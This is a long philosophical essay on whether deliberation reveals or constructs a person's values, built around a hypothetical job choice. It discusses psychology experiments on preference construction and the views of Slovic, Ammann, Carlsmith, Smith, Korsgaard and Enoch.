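Psychologists have found considerable evidence that people are often in Ana's position. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of reading it off a "master list". Much of his evidence concerns *procedure invariance*, the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should produce the same ranking, just as a pan balance and a sliding scale show the same object to be heavier.

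Preferences often fail this test. In a study published in 1973, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers at a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose each about equally often, but they set a higher minimum selling price for the long shot about 88 per cent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent asked more for the long shot.

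The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including the chance that people behave oddly around psychologists, and designed experiments to exclude them, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

These reversals alone do not show that the gamblers had no preference. Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later found that nearly two-thirds of such reversals came from people pricing the long shot too high. They explained that asking people for a sum of money draws their attention to the sums on offer. In a related study, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were not money but things like a dinner for two or a week of free cinema. Someone who definitely preferred the safer bet could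 easily overprice the long shot in this way. Slovic cautions, though, that calling the price too high does not establish that the choice reveals the person's true preference.

Another of his examples is harder to explain as a slip. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have picked the programme that saved more lives. People seem to care both about putting lives first and about spending money where it saves the most lives. Plausibly, many of them had never settled how to trade one off against the other.

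The experiments closest to Ana's case concern job offers. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) asked 80 students to rate features such as salary and commuting time, and later to choose between two imaginary jobs. One job offered a better salary and more holiday, and the other a shorter commute and a private office. They also told each student that one firm was in a fun part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. Most students chose the job in the fun area. On the whole, students also came to like the other features of the job they chose more than before, and those of the job they rejected less, even though a firm's location doesn't make a private office any better.

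In a second experiment, the researchers left out the information about location and told another 80 students to hold off deciding, because a takeover might eliminate one of the jobs. The students rated the features again before anyone asked which job they were leaning towards. Among those who later chose the better-paid job, the ratings had already shifted in its favour. Among those who chose the other job, the shift was clear only after the decision. If the same thing happens to Ana, the weight she gives to pay may rise as she leans towards job A. When she then explains that she chose A because pay matters more to her, she may be citing a preference that the choice helped to produce.

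### Preferences that stay the same

The marketing researcher Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that construction often plays an important part in preferences, but thinks his colleagues have read too much into the evidence. He argues that much of it reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute amounts and trade-offs, which leads them to rely on whatever comparison is at hand. Someone may thoroughly dislike commuting even if she can't say what avoiding a forty-minute commute is worth to her. Simonson also thinks that people have inherent preferences, including dispositions to like things that do not exist yet, and that these matter most when people experience a thing instead of choosing it from a description. Research Live's *Why do I like pillows?* lists some of his everyday examples, such as a liking for heavy metal or for facing forwards on a train. According to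 *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper, he also complains that researchers often sacrificed realism by choosing methods likely to produce construction effects.

*Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to Simonson, points out that people can construct the same preference repeatedly, and objects that his notion of an inherent preference is unclear. The first point is right. If Ana's rent is due every month and she always thinks of it first, she might arrive at a weight of 0.65 every time without having had that weight before she first worked it out. So getting the same answer repeatedly is weaker evidence of an existing value than getting it by many different methods. If she favours job B whether the questions begin with rent or with evenings, and whether she is choosing between the jobs or naming a salary that would change her mind, it would be strange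 to deny that she preferred B all along just because she works it out afresh each time.

There is also some evidence that preferences formed during a decision don't last. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) repeated the job task with 28 students and tested them again a week later. The students' ratings of how desirable each feature was shifted to favour the chosen job, but had returned to their starting levels by the second test. In another experiment, with 82 students, the shifts faded within fifteen minutes. The researchers concluded that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and are not bound by them in later decisions.

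That conclusion fits the desirability ratings better than the importance ratings, which correspond more closely to Ana's *w*. On a scale from 0 to 8, the importance of the features that counted against the chosen job fell from 5.7 to 4.57 and was still only 4.75 a week later. The students also answered the same questions at the beginning and the end, so some may have repeated answers they remembered.

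Still, the fading is a problem for the view that people construct everything they want on the spot, because the ratings had earlier levels to return to. It also suggests that Ana may not have formed a value, since forming one means settling the question in a way that outlasts the decision. If her weight of 0.65 no longer held by the evening and the whole range was open again, she would only have made a choice.

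Slovic limited his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs and careers. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in a 2006 collection also called *The Construction of Preference*, ask whether people must "sometimes" construct their preferences from whatever cues are available. The stronger claim that people have no preferences would be hard to defend, because people need materials to construct a preference from. Ana's friend could lead her to 0.45 or 0.65 but not to 0.1, because she already cared about money. If his questions had formed that concern too, nothing about her would have limited where he could lead her, and we could not explain why anyone resists persuasion.

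### Specifying a vague aim

The philosophers Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins reached a related view without experiments. They argued that people deliberate about ends as well as means, as Ana does when she decides whether "a successful career" means seniority or mastery.

Specifying an aim differs from making one up, because a specification can be wrong even where no single one is right. Ana cannot decide that success means being sacked every year, and if she tries out the idea of seniority and it doesn't appeal to her, she has reason to reject it.

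*1. Premise one* (Ammann 2023), the first full essay in a sequence on how values change, gives the example of Clara. She used to think honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and later came to think it also ruled out misleading people without saying anything false. She could instead have developed a view about white lies, or about whether it matters if someone is honest gladly or only out of duty. Ammann calls this *refinement* and counts it as a kind of value change, along with *development*, in which a person gains a value alongside her old ones, and *replacement*. But if Clara's earlier idea of honesty left it open whether misleading people was acceptable, she formed a value without replacing any.

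Ammann answers the objection that the later value was latent in Clara from the start with the example of a child who finds all violence atrocious. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to believe that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. If the outcome depends on what the child later reads and experiences, then the early attitude contained neither view. Ammann objects to the claim that the child had one of these views all along and observers just couldn't tell which, because it adds an unobservable entity without helping anyone predict what the child will come to think.

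Her reply works well against the claim that every adult value was latent in childhood, but it doesn't show that any particular value wasn't latent. Ammann adds a more general argument that people with limited minds keep meeting situations they had never conceived of. They cannot already have had a stance on each, so they must sometimes acquire a new one. Modern contraception, for example, raised questions about sex and marriage that earlier generations did not face.

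A defender of latent values could say that people only applied older and deeper values to these new situations. Ammann considers a version of this answer in which Garry, who comes to love poetry, has only found another way to get pleasure, which he valued throughout. She objects that one can suppose a fixed, deeper value whatever a person does, and that such a theory could not predict whether Garry will take up jazz next. The same worry applies to Stigler and Becker's claim that stable tastes explain apparent changes in preference. But an explanation that is always available can still be correct in a particular case. Pleasure probably was what Garry cared about if he drops poetry as soon as it stops pleasing him, but probably not if he keeps struggling with difficult poems that give him little enjoyment.

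### Reasoning towards a value one does not yet have

People also set out deliberately to acquire values. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this *aspiration*. In a passage Ammann quotes, she describes an aspiring person as acting on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". For instance, someone might go to good restaurants because she suspects haute cuisine has something she cannot yet appreciate. She has a reason to go, but she will fully understand it only if she comes to appreciate the food.

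In *Can We Change Values?*, a Minds Almost Meeting conversation with the economist Robin Hanson, Callard suggests that valuing something involves being disposed to believe it is valuable, to want it or want to take part in it, and to have feelings about it, such as a sense of loss when it goes. She believes square dancing is valuable but has no interest in doing it, so she doesn't value it. Hanson argues that people pick up their values hastily and should be as willing to revise them as their beliefs, for instance by checking their values for consistency. Callard agrees that she can ask whether continually buying dresses fits with wanting space in her bedroom, but points out that she would then be judging one value by another that she is holding fixed. She thinks people can improve their values more radically by coming to value more fully something they already value, while other concerns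 fade into the background.

This account helps with cases where reasoning neither clearly reveals a value nor clearly forms one. Perhaps Ana believes that free time is valuable but gets restless every Sunday and would rather be answering email. She then has part of the value. If she takes job B to learn to enjoy her weekends, she is acquiring the rest of it.

Aspiration can also fail. Ana might discover after a year that she was only trying to impress her friend. If she instead learns to love her weekends, she will probably say that she has come to see what is good about them. But she would probably say the same about running a department if she had spent the year learning to enjoy that, so her later satisfaction doesn't show that her earlier attitudes pointed to one and not the other. And if her interest in money fades along the way, she has lost a value she really had, even though she directed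 the process herself.

In other cases nobody can direct the process, because nobody can foresee where it will lead. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, which she calls *transformative*, change people in ways they cannot properly imagine beforehand. Ammann, summarising Paul, gives having a child as one example. Before her daughter was born, Ana could not have worked out how much she would care about spending Saturdays with her. A tendency to acquire a value is not the value itself, just as a person who would catch a cold if exposed to one does not already have a cold. So even if Ana was always going to love her child, she did not already have the value before her daughter was born.

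Paul's cases are good evidence that people gain values over their lives, but weaker evidence that reasoning forms values, since the new values in these cases come mostly from the experience itself.

### Whether a better procedure would settle it

Ana could have reached two different answers by her friend's method. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) gives reasons to doubt that even an ideal procedure, with full information and unlimited time, would lead to only one. He discusses the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value, and asks which idealised version that is.

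He begins with an imaginary robot whose programmers stored its goal, to maximise paperclips, where anyone can read it. One could make the robot much better informed and then check whether the goal had stayed the same. People have no such separate record of their values. Their desires, habits and feelings are tangled together, and the procedure is supposed to extract a coherent set of values from the tangle, so there is nothing to check the result against. If he is right, Enoch's comparison with a watch fails, because a better watch is one that comes closer to the correct time, and the procedure has no equivalent of the correct time.

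Carlsmith suspects that the order in which people learn things could affect which values they end up with, even if they eventually learn everything. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do this to her too. Should her idealised self read it? If she reads it, she will think it helped her see the truth, and if she doesn't, she may regard it as a kind of brainwashing. The requirement of full information favours reading the book, but someone could reasonably reject the requirement for that very reason.

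The person's own attitudes may not settle which procedure to use. Carlsmith points out that she may be as torn about procedures as about everything else, and that her present opinions about them could be mistaken. Asking what her idealised self would recommend is circular, just as it is circular to define sound deliberation as whatever a sound deliberator would favour. It is also not enough that the person who results from a procedure would approve of it, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would be glad of the brainwashing.

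Averaging the results would not help either, because someone would still have to decide which orders of questions to include. The average of Ana's two weights is 0.55, at which B beats A by 5.8 to 5.75. If her friend could also have begun with her pension and led her to 0.62, the average of all three weights would be about 0.57, and A would win. Velleman's complaint about Brandt, that one fact allows several equally vivid pictures, raises the same problem even for a single fact.

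Carlsmith allows that reasonable procedures may converge, and that even divergent ones could agree about a great deal. He doubts, for instance, that any plausible idealised version of him would devote itself to eating bricks. Similarly, whichever weight in her range Ana uses, she should reject a job that is worse than B for both pay and free time.

He concludes that where the procedures disagree, people have to create their values by choosing. He also thinks that people remain free to reject their idealised selves even if all the procedures agree. His argument about divergence doesn't support the second claim. If every careful way of thinking led Ana to prefer B, she could still take A, but this would look more like acting against her values than creating new ones.

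### Which influences are legitimate

Forming a value in someone can be objectionable even though it doesn't override an existing one. If Ana's friend knew that starting with rent would lead her to job A, he in effect made the decision for her. She can object that the question was hers to settle, even if he took away nothing she valued.

Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract, distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change because she worries that AI systems increasingly influence what people come to value. Legitimacy, as she uses the term, depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new value is good. In her example, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, spends weeks listening to it attentively, and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joined a cult that reveres it and uses drugs and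 coercive persuasion on its members. Ammann suggests the difference is largely that Daniel directed the process and could have stopped or redirected it at any point. In a third case, which she finds ambiguous, a recommendation system feeds Finley video after video about jazz until he is obsessed with it.

Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point, not a complete test, and Ana's conversation shows one thing it leaves out. She could have ended the conversation or changed the subject at any time, so she had more control than Finley. But she didn't know that the order of the questions would decide the outcome, so she had no reason to use that control. Her friend could have told her, or gone through the questions again starting with her evenings. If she then saw that her answer depended on where she began, she would know the matter was open and could settle it deliberately.

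Doctors face a version of this problem. Slovic reports an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about *shared decision-making*, in which the doctor supplies information and the patient decides according to her own preferences. If patients construct their preferences while the doctor informs them, the doctor helps construct those preferences, whether or not she means to. MacLean thought she should help consciously and without dominating the patient, though he had no simple rules for how. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic similarly concluded that people who design surveys asking what the public would pay to protect the environment should see themselves as architects rather than archaeologists.

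### The sense of having got oneself wrong

Six months after taking job A, Ana says she was wrong about what she wanted. If the conversation about her rent formed her preference, it isn't obvious what she could have been wrong about.

Often there is a simple explanation. She may have misjudged the job, or her values may have changed since. She may also be settling the open question again, this time in favour of free time, and assuming that this was her answer before. The experiments on job offers suggest why the new answer would feel like a discovery. As people move towards a choice, their opinions of its features shift to support it, so the choice can seem to rest on what mattered to them all along. That feeling is therefore poor evidence that they already held the value.

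Other cases do not fit this explanation. Imagine that Ana had turned down overtime for years, swapped shifts to keep her Saturdays free, and been miserable whenever she lost one, but had never put these facts together. Her friend didn't know about them, and she didn't mention them. Her weight on pay would then already have been perhaps 0.3, which gives A 4.5 and B 6.8, rather than open between 0.4 and 0.7. By starting with rent, her friend would have led her away from something she already valued. If people formed all their values when asked, this could not be a mistake, because Ana would have had no existing value to get wrong. The view that people form only some of their values when asked allows for the mistake, but someone who holds it has to look at how Ana lived before the conversation to find out whether she formed this value then or already had it.

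## The view that reasoning commits every agent to certain values

Whether reasoning reveals Ana's values or helps to form them, the values she ends up with depend partly on the ones she started with. Someone with other loyalties could reason just as carefully and come to care about something else. Some philosophers think certain values are exceptions, either because anyone who reasoned well enough would come to hold them or because anyone who acts at all is already committed to them. If these philosophers are right, Ana's friend could lead her to one of these values without pressing his own on her.

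Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that good reasoners would end up agreeing, but he has since withdrawn that argument. Christine Korsgaard argues that people commit themselves to valuing their own humanity simply by acting. Like Korsgaard, Smith now argues from what it is to be an agent, though in a different way.

### Smith's case for convergence

Smith wanted to explain how moral judgements can be objective and still move people to act. He distinguished the desires and beliefs that explain an action from the *normative reasons* that justify it. He proposed that a person has a normative reason to do whatever she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. To be fully rational, on his view, she would need to have all the relevant true beliefs, have no false ones, and deliberate correctly. He took this largely from Williams, but for him the main part of deliberating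 correctly was "systematic justification". *Converging on values* (Hubin, 1999) describes this as trying to fit one's desires into a more coherent and unified set. It is modelled on John Rawls's *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together.

None of this rules out two fully rational people wanting different things. But Smith claimed that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances, whatever they wanted at the start. He also held that if they would not converge, nobody has any normative reasons.

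One of Smith's grounds was that people can disagree about reasons. Suppose Ana says there is a reason to take the better-paid job, and her friend denies it. If reasons depend on each person's desires, Ana may be talking about her reasons and her friend about his, in which case they don't disagree. Smith's other ground was that Ana's starting desires are an accident of her history, and he thought an accident cannot justify anything. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, quotes his later remark that "arbitrariness, as such, always undermines normativity". For the same reason, Smith needed every possible rational being, not just every actual person, to converge on the same desires. If everyone alive wanted only pleasure, they would agree, but beings with a different history might have wanted something else.

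He also had reasons for expecting this. Suppose Ana becomes convinced that she would want free weekends if she were fully rational, but still doesn't want them. Smith thought her attitudes would fit together less well than those of someone with the same conviction and the matching desire. So if argument led people to the same beliefs about what is desirable, their desires should come to match those beliefs. Argument does seem to produce agreement. It has helped end moral disagreements that once looked permanent, and Smith thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but can be reached by reflection. He expected more agreement as religious thinking lost influence and people became better at critical thinking.

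### Tastes, ideals and thin agreement

The most obvious problem with this view is that people have different tastes. Smith prefers beer to wine, and it is hard to believe that wine drinkers are less rational than he is. He answers that a person's tastes are part of her circumstances. He and a wine drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to the bar with good wine, so in that sense their desires converge.

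Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, admires this answer but shows that it leaves a lot out. He borrows a distinction between tastes and *ideals* from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and this is an ideal because he wants not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. Not all ideals are moral. Someone may want to go on dressing fashionably even if she stops caring how she looks, without thinking that people who dress badly are immoral or irrational.

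Ana's love of free weekends could be a taste or an ideal. If it is a taste, she would happily work on Saturdays once she stopped minding. If it is an ideal, she wants never to become someone who gives up Saturdays with her daughter for money, even if she would then be content. Smith's convergence requires all rational agents to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and to share the same ideals. Ana's ideal would then have to disappear as she became rational or turn out to be one that reason requires of everyone. Either way, she would be wrong to regard it as a personal choice about what sort of mother to be.

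Agreement is easier to find when people's desires are described vaguely. Two people who both want to listen to the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud have much more in common than two people who both want to listen to music. Sobel calls the more specific kind of agreement thicker. Perhaps all rational agents want to live a good life, but that agreement is so thin that Ana and a colleague who works every weekend already share it. Smith had not said how specific the shared desires would be, so Sobel worried that Smith could answer any apparent disagreement by describing the desires more vaguely.

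Sobel also denied that reasons require convergence. People who argue about what Ana has reason to do are all talking about Ana. If her reasons depend on what she would want after deliberating properly, there is a fact about them, just as there is a fact about what red wine does to the body, and people can be wrong about it. Arbitrary desires also seem able to give reasons. Sobel prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, which gives him a reason to choose it, though he would be just as rational without the preference. On Smith's view, if rational agents failed to converge, nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain. Sobel found this hard to take seriously, and it is a very good objection to the claim that *all* reasons depend on convergence, but a weaker one to the claim that moral reasons do.

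Sobel was equally doubtful about the historical evidence. He argued that much moral agreement came about through bad arguments, or through arguments put to people who were in no position to object. The people who came to agree often already shared a moral education and vocabulary, and much of their agreement rested on religion, which Smith himself thought had held moral reasoning back. Smith needed cases in which facts and logic led radically different cultures to agree, and Sobel saw none in Smith's book.

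### What coherence can and cannot do

Hubin asked whether anything in Smith's procedure would make people agree. Smith had defined the right desires as those that correct deliberation produces, so he could not define correct deliberation by whether it produces them. Any agreement would therefore have to come from correct beliefs and coherence.

Hubin thinks deliberation can do more to change people's desires than many Humeans allow. Someone who loves dangerous sports for their own sake may learn that they frighten his family, and try to rid himself of the desire because he cares more about not frightening them. Two people who care only about their friends may look for a relevant difference between friends and strangers, fail to find one, and come to care about everybody. But both changes depend on something the people already cared about. Hubin compares someone who wants others to flourish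 with someone who wants them to suffer and die, in each case for its own sake. He sees no reason to think that the two would ever agree, however well informed they were and however thoroughly they unified their desires. Perhaps nobody is like the second person, or anyone who is has other desires that would change his mind, but that would be a lucky fact about human nature. Even if all human beings who deliberated well agreed, their humanity might explain the agreement better than their rationality, so a study in which reflective people reached the same values would not show that reason requires those values.

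Deliberation could also widen disagreements. Hubin imagines two people who differ slightly over how progressive income tax should be. As they learn more and make their views more systematic, one might become a radical egalitarian and the other a supporter of laissez-faire.

Deliberation could also lead a single person to different values. Hubin's *underdetermination thesis* is that, from at least one set of desires, a person could reach any of two or more new sets by correcting her beliefs and deliberating as Smith describes, without any rational error. Suppose Ana wants to help her mother and her sister, both of whom nursed her through an illness. She could unify these desires by wanting to help her relatives, or by wanting to repay people who have looked after her. Both fit her original desires, but the first would extend to a cousin who has never done anything for her, and the second to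 a neighbour who has done a great deal. Hubin compares this with the way many theories can fit the same observations. If nothing else about Ana favours either way of unifying her desires, she would be forming a value through the procedure that Smith expected to lead everyone to the same values.

Hubin even questions whether unifying one's desires is an improvement. He imagines wanting to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. He could make these desires more unified by coming to want all three berries and neither citrus fruit, but it is hard to say what mistake this would correct.

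### Shinger and Shcanlon

Thirty years after the book, Smith (2024) judged in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that his argument for convergence had failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each carefully considers the other's premises, rejects them on grounds that satisfy him, and reaches reflective equilibrium. Shinger ends up with a utilitarian's beliefs and desires and Shcanlon with a contractualist's, and neither regards the other as an equally good judge of such things.

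Perhaps Shcanlon or Shinger started from bad premises. Reflective equilibrium cannot make up for that, because bad premises lead to bad conclusions. But Smith could not say which of them had done so. He had defined the desirable as whatever ideal reasoners would converge on wanting, so he could not, without circularity, identify ideal reasoners as those whose premises lead to knowledge of what is desirable. In 1994 he had suggested that people whose premises lack credibility are guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now accepts that he never showed how to recognise either fault without assuming which desires an ideal reasoner would have. For example, Shcanlon may think Shinger arrogant for sticking to utilitarianism despite so many good objections, and Shinger may think Shcanlon arrogant too.

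Anyone who treats an unexpected conclusion as a sign of unfinished reasoning risks the same circular reasoning. Suppose a counsellor takes a hundred clients through the questions that Ana's friend asked. Eighty finish by caring most about their families, and twenty by caring most about money. He thinks nobody who had really thought it through would put money first, so he asks the twenty to go over the questions again. Suppose half of those who repeat the exercise change their answer each time, whether from insight or fatigue. If he sends back only those who still put money first, ten remain after one repeat and five after two, and he can report that 95 per cent of his clients converge on family. If he had done the same with the eighty who put family first, only twenty of them would still have done so after two repeats, and he could have reported that 80 per cent converge on money.

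He can do better by looking for faults that he could recognise without knowing the client's conclusion, such as a false belief about how often a firm asks for weekend work. He would also have to look for them in the clients whose answers he likes. Disagreement is evidence of a mistake when we already have good reason to think that a question has only one correct answer. If ninety-nine people add up a column of figures and get the same total, the hundredth has probably made a mistake. Smith was trying to establish that careful reasoning about values has only one correct outcome, so he could not rely on that claim to show that someone who reached a different outcome had reasoned badly. Shinger's failure to agree with Shcanlon therefore doesn't show that Shinger is wrong, though he may be.

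### Korsgaard's argument from valuing anything

Constitutivists ask what Shinger and Shcanlon must already value in order to act, or what being an agent requires of them. They do not have to predict where the two men would end up.

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard begins with the human ability to step back from a desire and ask whether it gives one a reason to act. Once a person has asked this, she cannot just act on whichever desire is strongest. She has to decide whether to endorse the desire, and she needs a principle for deciding. Korsgaard thinks that people's principles express their *practical identities*, the descriptions under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living. One person may have several, such as friend, citizen and member of a religion. A woman named Ana might refuse to work on Saturdays because she is a mother, and check her figures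 twice because she is a professional.

Most of these identities are optional. Ana could leave her profession and lose the reasons that came with it. But if she gave up every practical identity, she would have no reasons left, and Korsgaard thinks that a reflective being without reasons could not act. Ana therefore needs at least one practical identity because she is human, which for Korsgaard means being a reflective creature who acts on reasons. Korsgaard concludes that Ana cannot treat any of her identities as a source of reasons without also valuing her own humanity, on which they all depend.

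A common objection is that something can be necessary for valuing anything without being valuable itself. Ana could not value anything without oxygen, but she needn't care about oxygen for its own sake. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, replies that her argument does not need the general principle that whatever is necessary for valuing is itself valuable. She now says that valuing a person means treating what that person cares about as mattering. Ana treats her own interests as mattering just because they are hers, so on this account she already values herself.

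This answers the oxygen example, since nobody can value oxygen by taking an interest in its concerns. It is less clear that people treat their interests as mattering just because they are their own. If someone asks Ana why she wants her Saturdays free, she may say that her daughter needs her, which is a reason about her daughter. Korsgaard could answer that other children also need their parents at weekends, and that Ana puts this child first because of her own attachment. But that attachment can explain why Ana responds to her daughter's needs without being what she values. Korsgaard's argument fits Ana's wish for a bigger kitchen better, if her only reason is that she would like one.

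So far, the argument concerns only Ana's own humanity, and she could accept it and remain completely selfish. *Valuing humanity* explains that Korsgaard extends the argument to other people by drawing on Wittgenstein to argue that reasons are public. If Ana's humanity can give her a reason to act, it can give other people one, and theirs can give one to her. This is the weakest step, because it requires people to share one another's reasons as well as understand them. If Ana is competing with another candidate for a job, she can understand why he has a reason to prepare for the interview without concluding that she has a reason to help him. Korsgaard had already acknowledged a similar gap elsewhere in the book. She argues there that a free will must act on some law, but she accepts that this doesn't settle whether the law covers the desire of the moment, the interests of a whole life or every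 rational being, so an egoist can meet the requirement too.

If the argument works, Ana has valued her humanity all along, and her friend could take her through it without changing her values. But being committed to valuing something may not be the same as caring about it. Someone who believes the premises of a valid argument is committed to its conclusion, yet he may never have drawn it, and he might give up a premise when he sees what follows from it. Suppose Ana has only ever cared about herself as someone useful to her family. If the argument persuades her to care about her humanity for its own sake, she seems to have formed a new value rather than discovered one she already had.

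### Smith's argument from what an agent is

Smith's current argument relies on what the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called *goodness-fixing kinds*. Anyone who knows what a toaster is knows roughly what makes a toaster good. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, lists burglars and tennis players among Smith's other examples. Burglars show that the standard need not be a moral one, and Smith thinks that "agent" is another kind like these. The argument in Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, goes roughly as follows:

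1. An agent is a being that can find out what the world is like and satisfy its desires in it. An ideal agent has these capacities to the full and exercises them robustly, so that it would still do well if its circumstances or desires were somewhat different.
2. A person has a reason to do whatever her ideal counterpart would want her to do.
3. Agents last through time, so a person's later self depends on her earlier self, who could deceive her, undermine her plans or let her abilities decay.
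4. If the earlier self refrains only because she happens not to want to do these things, the later self's agency is fragile. An ideal agent must therefore want, for its own sake, to keep her capacities and not to interfere with her later use of them.
5. Agents depend on one another in the same way. An ideal agent must therefore live among other ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have these capacities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
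6. Everyone therefore has a reason to help others to have the capacities of an agent, a reason not to interfere with their use, and otherwise a reason to do whatever she wants.

Smith thinks this shows that Humeans contradict themselves. They hold that an ideal agent could have any basic desires, but if Smith is right, every ideal agent must have these particular ones.

Smith expects much less agreement than he did in 1994. Ideal agents would all want to help and not to interfere, but could otherwise live very differently. In his 2024 paper, he says he was wrong to insist that non-moral reasons cannot be arbitrary, largely conceding Sobel's point about ice cream. Ana could take either job, unless one would involve interfering with people or leave her daughter without help that she needed more than Ana needed the job.

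The weakest step is the one from a person's own future to other people. Ana's agency would be more secure if other people did not want to interfere with hers, but it doesn't follow that she has to want theirs to be secure. A burglar's loot is also safer if other burglars don't rob him, but he can rob them and still be an excellent burglar. Davis notes that this step has long been controversial among constitutivists. He reports Smith's earlier answer that it would be arbitrary to care about one's own capacities and not other people's, since the cases are alike. But they differ in that only Ana's future self will be Ana. An egoist thinks this difference is the one that matters, and calling it arbitrary doesn't show that he is wrong.

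In the current version, ideal agents exist only in communities, so each must have the desires that the others rely on. The standard for Ana therefore depends partly on what she does for other people's agency. Someone who accepted at the start that a good agent is good at knowing the world and getting what she wants has not yet agreed to this added requirement.

In his 2024 paper, Smith also considers an agent who is safe because she can dominate everyone else. He objects that her agency is fragile, because she would be at other people's mercy if she lost her power. The peaceful agent seems to face a similar danger if her neighbours turn hostile. Smith answers that his agents have self-control, so a neighbour who lost the desire not to interfere would recognise that he still had a reason to hold back, and would do so. But such self-control protects her only from neighbours who remain close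 to ideal, and Smith says he has not shown that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one.

Even people who accepted every step of the argument could disagree about what to do. Smith imagines a scale of pains from agony, which can stop someone from acting at all, to a feeling too faint to interfere with anyone. There is no exact point on the scale at which causing pain becomes interference. He also thinks that whether helping outweighs not interfering depends on which option is most like what would happen in a world of ideal agents. Davis, working within Smith's framework, argues that not interfering should take priority. Smith and Davis might well disagree about whether to stop a friend from taking a drug that will damage his judgement.

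Smith suggests that reflective equilibrium could make the reasons more precise. This time, people would start only from convictions that reflect Enlightenment values such as freedom, equality and respect, so nobody could start from monstrous convictions and end up justifying them. This precaution is sensible if the argument for those values has already succeeded. But if the argument's step to other people fails, the restriction excludes some reasoners because of what they value, and the problem of Singer and Scanlon returns.

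### Whether anyone could decline to be an agent

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects to the whole approach. He imagines a *shmagent*, a being as much like an agent as possible but without the features that all agents must have. If Korsgaard told the shmagent that every agent must have a certain aim, he could reply that she may classify him however she likes and that he is happy as a shmagent. Similarly, chess players must move their bishops diagonally, but this rule gives nobody a reason to play chess instead of a similar game with different rules. Enoch argues that the requirements of agency bind someone only if he has a reason to be an agent, and that constitutivists cannot get that reason from the nature of agency.

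Some constitutivists answer that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Only agents ask for reasons, so anyone who asks why he should be an agent already is one, and he cannot decide as a non-agent whether to become one. In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Silverstein argues that philosophers on both sides have mistaken the source of the authority of agency's standard, and that this authority does not depend on agency justifying itself. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* replies more simply that being an agent could give someone reasons to act even if nothing gives her a reason to be an agent. This seems right. Ana has reasons to look after her daughter because she is a mother, whether or not she had any reason to become one.

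Enoch may therefore be asking too much when he demands a reason to be an agent. But being unable to escape an activity does not by itself give anyone a reason to meet its standards. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess may still have no reason to play well.

This is more of a problem for Smith than for Korsgaard. Korsgaard argues that nobody can act without valuing their own humanity, so if she is right, a person who acts while claiming not to value it has misunderstood herself. Smith argues only that *ideal* agents want to help others and not to interfere with them. A person without these desires is still an agent, just as a toaster that burns the bread is still a toaster, so she can ask, while still an agent, why she should be a better one.

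Imagine an executive who is excellent at getting what she wants and doesn't care about her competitors. Smith could tell her that her ideal counterpart would care, and that she is incoherent if she believes this and still doesn't care. She might reply that she can understand what an ideal agent would be like without wanting to resemble one, just as she can understand what an ideal parasite would be like without wanting to resemble that. Smith may have a good answer. But anyone who only wanted to find out what she values would have to record that she doesn't care about her competitors, even if her ideal counterpart would.

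## Whether thinking about one's reasons alters what one wants

For most of the hour, Ana's friend asked her why she wanted what she said she wanted. If this only brought out reasons she already had, her answers are good evidence of her values. But the questioning might have changed how much weight she gave to pay and free time. Psychologists have tested this by asking only some participants for their reasons, and by tricking people into explaining choices they never made.

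### Jams and posters

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation between the students' rankings and those of trained tasters was 0.55 for students who gave no reasons for their preferences and 0.11 for those who did (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship). In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take. Those who analysed their reasons, and those who assessed every piece of information about every course, made choices that matched expert opinion less well than the control group's did.

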